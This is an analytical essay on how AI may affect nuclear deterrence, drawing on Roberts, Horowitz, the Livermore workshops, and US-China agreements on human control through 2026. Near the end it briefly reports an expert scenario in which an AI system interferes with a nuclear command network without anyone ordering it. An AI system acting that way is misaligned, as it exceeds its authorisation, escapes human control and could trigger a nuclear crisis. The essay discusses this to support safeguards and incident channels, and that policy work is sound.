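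Attackers used to avoid sending a third warhead because the first explosions could destroy or deflect it. Lieber and Press argue that better accuracy has largely removed this problem. Better accuracy also allows smaller explosions. The radius of destruction grows with the cube root of a warhead's explosive power, so an attacker who halves the typical miss distance can use a warhead one-eighth as powerful. The attacker could also set it off high enough to cause little fallout. A leader might be more tempted to order a strike that would kill fewer civilians.

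AI matters most in the search for mobile launchers and submarines, which, unlike silos, can move. Press expects it to pick out faint patterns in large amounts of sensor data. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, doubts that this would be enough. An attacker who locates a launcher still has to send its location to a weapon and get the weapon there before the launcher drives away, and must do this for every launcher at once across a large country. At sea, underwater drones have limited power and communicate poorly, and an attacker would need an enormous number of sensors.

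Defenders also have cheap countermeasures. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, described some of them in a March 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Even with weaker AI than the attacker's, a country can create doubt by hanging netting over roads, building decoy launchers or playing recordings of submarines underwater.

The evidence that counterforce strikes would work is weaker for the largest arsenals. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, observes that Lieber and Press had to rely on Cold War data about submarines because the current data are secret. Their analysis of road coverage concerned North Korea, and they acknowledge in a footnote that the results do not apply directly to Russia or China. Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas (2019), in *Correspondence*, object that Lieber and Press offer no technically valid basis for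 thinking American submarines are vulnerable.

Lieber and Press themselves accept that a careful country can still protect its weapons, though they expect the strongest powers to do this and smaller ones to struggle. Roberts's premise therefore holds up reasonably well for the United States, Russia and probably China, but less well for North Korea. His own policy would have the United States escape mutual vulnerability with North Korea, so his claim that nobody can escape it must apply only to major powers.

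### Other routes to nuclear use

New technology may affect the nuclear threshold more than marginally even if every major power can retaliate. Roberts's standard of complete success may be the wrong one. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy explained that the US government has long favoured "damage limitation", the idea that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. AI that let an attacker destroy 90 percent of an arsenal would be valuable for that purpose, even though it would be nearly worthless by Roberts's standard. A government that believed it could limit the damage might take more risks in a crisis, and its enemy might fear that it would.

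A nuclear war could also begin without anyone planning a disarming strike. Roberts quotes James Acton's argument that each side in a conventional war would have good reasons to attack the other's satellites and communications that serve both conventional and nuclear forces. The side under attack might then lose part of its nuclear command system and suspect that a nuclear attack was coming.

Kroenig (2021) is less worried. In *Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War?*, he calls "use it or lose it" a false dilemma, because a threatened government has choices other than waiting to be disarmed or starting a nuclear war, which is the riskiest option. This supports Roberts's view that technology will not easily push a country into a first strike.

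But Kroenig's main argument challenges Roberts's assessment. A technology could raise the danger of nuclear war by shifting the local military balance, even if it doesn't threaten nuclear weapons. For example, drones directed by AI could make an invasion of Taiwan look easier, and a regional war might turn nuclear.

The limited nuclear strikes in Roberts's own account of Russian strategy fit this argument. A leader who orders one expects the enemy's arsenal to survive and bets that the enemy won't use it. The arsenal's survival is therefore little evidence of whether new technology makes leaders more likely to take that risk. Roberts's first premise is a good reason to doubt that AI will lead to a surprise disarming attack, but a much weaker reason to expect only a marginal effect on nuclear use in general.

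### AI since the review

Roberts's sources stopped at the end of 2020. Horowitz writes that a growing number of studies since then have dealt with large language models and other advanced systems. He argues that governments have only begun to bring AI into nuclear operations, so there is still no evidence that could settle the debate. Roberts's complaint about the lack of data is still valid on this point five years later.

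Horowitz also explains when the optimists and the pessimists might each be right. When a technology is new, its users often trust it too much. After some accidents, they may trust it too little, even as it improves. With experience, their expectations come to match its performance. He thinks AI is most dangerous to stability in the first period, when a military might rely on an attack-warning system trained largely on simulated attacks. In the second, the military might ignore a good system that could have exposed a false alarm. Fast and reliable detection would give leaders more time to think.

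Horowitz expects a government's choices about automation to depend mainly on its confidence in its second-strike capability. A secure country has little reason to accept unreliable automation, but North Korea or Pakistan might find it attractive. Roberts treats surviving weapons mainly as a reason for an attacker to hold back. Horowitz shows that doubts about survival can also change the defender's behaviour, long before any attacker could carry out a disarming strike.

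Some newer work considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most tasks as well as people can, which Roberts did not examine in 2021. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection, includes a chapter in which the political scientist James Fearon defends a view close to Roberts's. Fearon argues that even AGI could not make a disarming strike reliable, because an enormous number of things would have to go right in an operation nobody could test beforehand. A country facing perfect missile defences could still smuggle nuclear devices into its enemy's territory. Also in the collection, Miles Brundage forecasts that by 2027 AI will be able to do most of the economically valuable work that people do on computers.

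At that pace, Roberts's first premise, which he qualified with "so far," might not continue to hold. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the danger depends on whether AI improves faster than threatened countries can adapt. If it does, one side's weapons could be exposed for periods of time. He and Lalwani still doubt that a president would risk the country because an AI system reported that it had found every Chinese weapon. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) is more pessimistic.

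### Whether restraint follows competition

Fast progress could also make restraint less likely. Roberts's hope for restraint depends on rivals concluding that no advantage will last, but each new generation of AI could revive their hope of winning. A government that expected its lead to be brief might hurry to use it. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think deterrence will probably survive because countries will respond to each other's advances, but those responses amount to an arms race. Countries might build more warheads, or give junior commanders authority to launch them, which would increase the risk of an accident.

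Restraint might also have to take a different form from the treaties Roberts worked on. Press points out that equal cuts in nuclear weapons used to remove both targets and the weapons that could hit them. Conventional missiles can now threaten some of the same targets, so cuts that exclude those missiles could make both sides more vulnerable. Kroenig wants arms control to preserve the present distribution of power and would deny Russia and China new military technology, which gives them little reason to agree.

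Rules about behaviour look more promising than limits on numbers. Horowitz proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement. Under it, governments would share information about the systems they deploy. This resembles the "rules of the road" Roberts had in mind, and governments could negotiate it while they still hoped for an advantage.

Roberts expects a near miss to prompt such rules, but it may be less instructive than he hopes. In the interview, Winter-Levy noted that rivals could see a country filling the ocean with sensors but might not notice that its AI had become much better at analysing intelligence the country already collected. If such a system brought one side close to attacking, the other might never find out.

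## What the Livermore workshops said about AI and human control of nuclear weapons

In September 2018 and January 2024, Roberts's center held workshops where officials, scholars and engineers discussed how AI might affect international security, including nuclear deterrence. Neither group thought governments were about to let machines launch nuclear weapons. The harder problem is how much control a leader keeps when AI supplies the warning of an attack and the list of possible responses. Three of Roberts's colleagues examined this problem in a 2022 study.

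The workshop summaries report what unnamed participants said. Gasser, Loss and Reddie (2018), in *Assessing the Strategic Effects of Artificial Intelligence*, warn readers not to attribute the views to the organisers or the US government. The summaries are therefore not evidence of what Roberts thinks, even though he ran the center that hosted both workshops. They also don't record how many people held each view, so they show that informed people took an argument seriously, but not that most experts agreed with it.

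### The 2018 workshop

The center held the 2018 workshop with Technology for Global Security, a non-profit that later became the Institute for Security and Technology. Participants discussed whether the United States should change its approach to nuclear deterrence because of AI. Loss (2018), in *Annotated Bibliography for Workshop*, asked whether such a change would be necessary by the end of the next decade.

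Some participants said that an AI arms race had already begun. Others thought AI was overrated, at least in the near term. They pointed out that training data was unreliable, that neural networks made perplexing mistakes, and that operators couldn't trace how a system had reached its conclusion. An enemy could also tamper with the data in ways that neither a person nor the network would detect.

These views are compatible, because governments can race to acquire something that doesn't work yet. Gasser and colleagues describe how each government could worry about what its rivals may be gaining from AI, feel compelled to compete, and so confirm its rivals' fears. They compare this to the arms race instability of the Cold War. A government might also deploy an unreliable system early because it expects its rivals to do the same.

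The participants' main nuclear worry was that AI-assisted surveillance and accurate conventional missiles could make a disarming strike possible, with better missile defences stopping the few weapons that survived. A country that feared such an attack would have good reason to build more mobile launchers and adopt "launch on warning", which means firing its missiles when its sensors indicate an attack, before the attacker's weapons land. Under that policy, its missiles would no longer have to survive a strike, but a false alarm could start a nuclear war.

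The participants thought that a successful disarming strike was still not possible, but that the fear of one could be enough to set off this chain of events. They cited Vladimir Putin's boasts about new weapons that could evade American defences as a sign that this fear was already influencing Russia. Roberts's 2021 argument about surviving arsenals does not remove this worry because, as Horowitz notes, a defender's doubts can matter long before a disarming strike is possible.

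China is a possible example. Loss's reading list includes a 2018 article by Lora Saalman, who found that Chinese analysts worried much more than American ones about failing to detect a stealthy conventional strike. She argued that China's efforts to avoid such a failure, including greater automation and reported internal discussion of launch on warning, could make a false alarm more likely.

The participants also thought AI could make deterrence safer by helping defenders notice intruders in military networks and by improving the processing of early-warning radar signals. Zachary Davis's 2019 paper, which Roberts quoted in his review, also left open whether AI's benefits would outweigh its risks.

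The workshop participants thought AI might help inspectors verify treaties on other weapons, but they doubted that traditional arms control could limit AI itself, because most of it has both civilian and military uses. For example, a traffic planner or an officer hunting for missile launchers could use the same program to recognise vehicles in satellite images. Inspectors can count missile silos, but they would have nothing to count if a government copied such a program. Gasser and colleagues add that hotlines between leaders might not adapt easily to the new risks. The participants still wanted the United States, Russia and China to discuss AI in future talks on strategic stability.

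### What had changed by 2024

More than 50 people from the United States and allied countries attended the January 2024 workshop. ChatGPT had appeared just over a year earlier, and participants were more impressed by AI than the 2018 group had been. *Techno-Optimism, Geopolitics, and the Future of AI* (Buchanan, Christenson and colleagues, 2024) reports that panelists agreed AI would become a ubiquitous general-purpose technology sooner than they had first expected.

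They were nevertheless less worried about nuclear weapons. The panel on nuclear stability, one of seven, concluded that competition in AI and its use in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) posed "little risk to stability". NC3 means the sensors, networks and procedures through which leaders learn of an attack and order the use of nuclear weapons. The panelists stressed that AI's role in nuclear decisions at the time did not include launching weapons by itself.

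But the panelists thought AI would upset stability if it made nuclear forces much less likely to survive a first strike, which had also worried the 2018 group. They had more reason than that group to think the forces would survive, because AI can help to hide weapons as well as find them. One future they imagined was a race between decoys and systems for spotting them.

The panel's treatment of early warning is less convincing. Buchanan and colleagues list improvements to early-warning systems among the "low-risk applications" of AI, alongside logistics and predicting when equipment will need maintenance. But a false warning of a missile attack could lead a president to start a nuclear war, whereas a wrong prediction of engine failure keeps a bomber in the hangar for a day. The panelists did recognise that AI systems can have biases and flaws that are not immediately apparent, and they wanted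 leaders to have more reason to trust the systems before using them in decisions.

The participants also expected that hallucinations (false statements that a language model presents as fact) and security weaknesses would keep the US government from using large language models in national security missions. Military use of AI in general has grown quickly since then. In May 2026, the South China Morning Post reported that the American military had used AI extensively in the war on Iran.

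The 2024 group put less emphasis on verification and more on norms, which can shape behaviour before governments are ready for a treaty. Its members also wanted regulators to apply existing laws to AI. For example, someone who uses a chatbot to plan a chemical attack still has to make and release the chemical, and will probably commit crimes along the way that police can detect. This approach is much harder to apply to nuclear command systems, which governments keep secret from one another.

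The two workshops can't show how expert opinion changed over those five years because they had different participants and subjects. The 2018 workshop was about strategic stability throughout, while the 2024 workshop covered topics from biosecurity to alliance politics.

### When a person decides but AI supplies the warning

The 2018 group thought it "highly unlikely" that leaders would knowingly give AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Gasser and colleagues explain that leaders of both democracies and autocracies would want to keep such a momentous decision for themselves. This is plausible, since a dictator has at least as much reason as a president to fear losing control of the arsenal.

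But a leader can keep the authority to decide and still have little control over the decision. Launch on warning, which the same group feared AI would encourage, could leave a leader only minutes to judge whether an alarm was real.

Durkalec, Peczeli and Radzinsky (2022) examine this problem in more detail in *Nuclear Decision-Making, Complexity, and Emerging and Disruptive Technologies*. They imagine a regional war between nuclear powers in 2025–2030 that begins with conventional weapons, and follow a leader through five decisions, from whether to make nuclear threats to whether to launch an all-out attack. For each decision, they consider how AI and other new technologies would affect what the leader knows and which options look attractive.

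AI could help the leader avoid a hasty decision. It could combine intelligence from drones and satellites as it arrives, and suggest alternatives to using nuclear weapons. But a sophisticated system can seem more objective than it is, and even its designers may be unable to explain a particular result. Intelligence agencies, the armed forces and the leader's own staff may also use different systems that produce contradictory results, which could leave the leader confused or unable to decide.

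Even a very accurate system can mislead a leader who doesn't know how to interpret its warnings. Suppose that on any given day of a crisis, the chance of a nuclear attack is 1 in 10,000. An AI system detects 99 percent of attacks and raises a false alarm on only 1 in 1,000 days without an attack. False alarms are then about ten times as common as correct ones, so when the alarm sounds, the chance that an attack is under way is only about 9 percent.

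If a second system had the same error rates but its mistakes were independent of the first system's, the chance of a real attack when both raised the alarm would be about 99 percent. But two systems that learned from the same simulated attacks, or that rely on the same satellites, could make the same mistakes. In the worst case, the second alarm would add no information and the chance would still be 9 percent. The leader might not have time to find out why both systems had raised the alarm.

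AI could also influence the choice of response. Durkalec and colleagues suggest that a decision-support tool could use live data on enemy forces to estimate what a limited nuclear strike would achieve. A leader who is losing the war might find it hard to resist a system that offered "a compelling pathway to avoiding defeat". Such a tool would probably be better at estimating how many tanks the strike would destroy than at predicting whether the enemy's leader would back down. The enemy's reaction would determine whether the strike ended the war or widened it.

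Later in the war, the leader might have lost many of these systems to enemy attacks. Durkalec and colleagues expect the leader's trust in the remaining systems to depend on how well they had performed earlier. They also warn that a desperate leader might accept high error rates in the search for enemy weapons, because even a partly successful attack would destroy many of those weapons.

The study is a thought exercise and offers no experimental evidence. Its main table lists every technological effect at every decision point as both positive and negative, so the study cannot predict whether AI would make nuclear war more or less likely overall. Durkalec and colleagues expect politics, culture and military aims to matter more than technology in many cases. The study is most useful as a guide to where human control might fail.

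They recommend that governments use these technologies more in nuclear exercises and test the systems' resilience when reviewing their nuclear forces. An exercise could test whether officials would overrule an AI system that gives a wrong answer with high confidence. A secure second-strike capability also protects human control, because a leader who has one can wait to see whether the reported warheads arrive.

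### What governments have promised

In a 2022 paper for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France jointly promised to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. Because the promise includes informing a decision, it could cover warning systems and advice as well as the launch order.

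The three governments did not define which actions are critical or what a person must do to be involved. An officer is involved in the decision if they compare an AI system's warning with the original radar data, but also, in a weaker sense, if they forward the warning without checking it.

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It was the first such agreement between the two countries and followed months of reported Chinese resistance to nuclear arms talks, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*.

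The Lima agreement is narrower than the 2022 commitment because it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Either country could automate its warning systems and its choice of targets without breaking the agreement. The agreement also doesn't specify which human must decide, so a government could give junior commanders the authority to launch and still comply.

If the 2018 group was right about how leaders think, Biden and Xi gave up an option that neither country wanted. The agreement could still give officials a basis for discussing harder cases. But neither government could easily check whether the other was complying, since that would require access to some of the other's most secret computer systems.

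### Talks in late 2026

Before Donald Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, the South China Morning Post reported that they might move towards discussing the Lima agreement in more detail. When Xi visited the White House in September, they agreed instead to hold a dialogue on AI and create a channel for reporting AI-related incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a brief official announcement, reports both points.

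In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) compares the two governments' accounts of that meeting. The Chinese account included a statement that AI "must be kept under human control". The American one described the planned talks as a dialogue on "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Lonergan notes that the arrangements have no means of verification or enforcement and would not restrain either country's AI development. She classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps to make rivals less secretive and help them communicate, so that an accident or misunderstanding is less likely to escalate.

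Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the American aims on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command".

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen later that month. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in any military decisions AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). These are different standards. A drone that chose and attacked a single truck without human involvement would break the first but perhaps not the second. "Involved" is also weaker than the human "control" over nuclear weapons that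 Biden and Xi had promised.

*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the agreement will work. At the same summit, the two leaders took opposing positions on international rules for AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

Roberts had suggested that rivals might turn from competition to restraint once they lost hope of a lasting advantage. These modest agreements have come while both countries are still competing for an advantage. Bessent said in the same interview that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead over China.

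The incident channel addresses a danger that promises about launch decisions do not cover. In AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), experts from an unofficial US-China dialogue describe a scenario in which an AI system interferes with a nuclear command network. Washington or Beijing might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked. People would still control every nuclear weapon, but they might use one in response to interference that nobody had ordered.

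With a working channel, Beijing could tell Washington that it had not ordered the interference. American officials would be more likely to believe this if the two governments had already shared information about smaller incidents. The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* outlines the experts' other proposals, which include putting nuclear systems off limits and requiring human control over cyberattacks with serious consequences. A ban on interfering with nuclear systems would be more useful than a hotline if both sides kept to it, but a government that discovered an intruder might still not know who was responsible.

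The New START nuclear arms control treaty expired in February 2026 without a replacement. In Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), researchers at the University of Pennsylvania argue that governments are unlikely to rebuild the old system of treaties now that there are three major nuclear powers. They think agreements on AI and nuclear weapons may be easier to reach than those on other nuclear issues or uses of AI. They have begun a project to find measures that Washington and Beijing might both accept.

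A large gap remains because Russia is not a party to the 2022 commitment, the Lima agreement or the understandings that Trump and Xi reached in 2026. The 2018 workshop participants wanted all three powers to discuss AI and nuclear stability.
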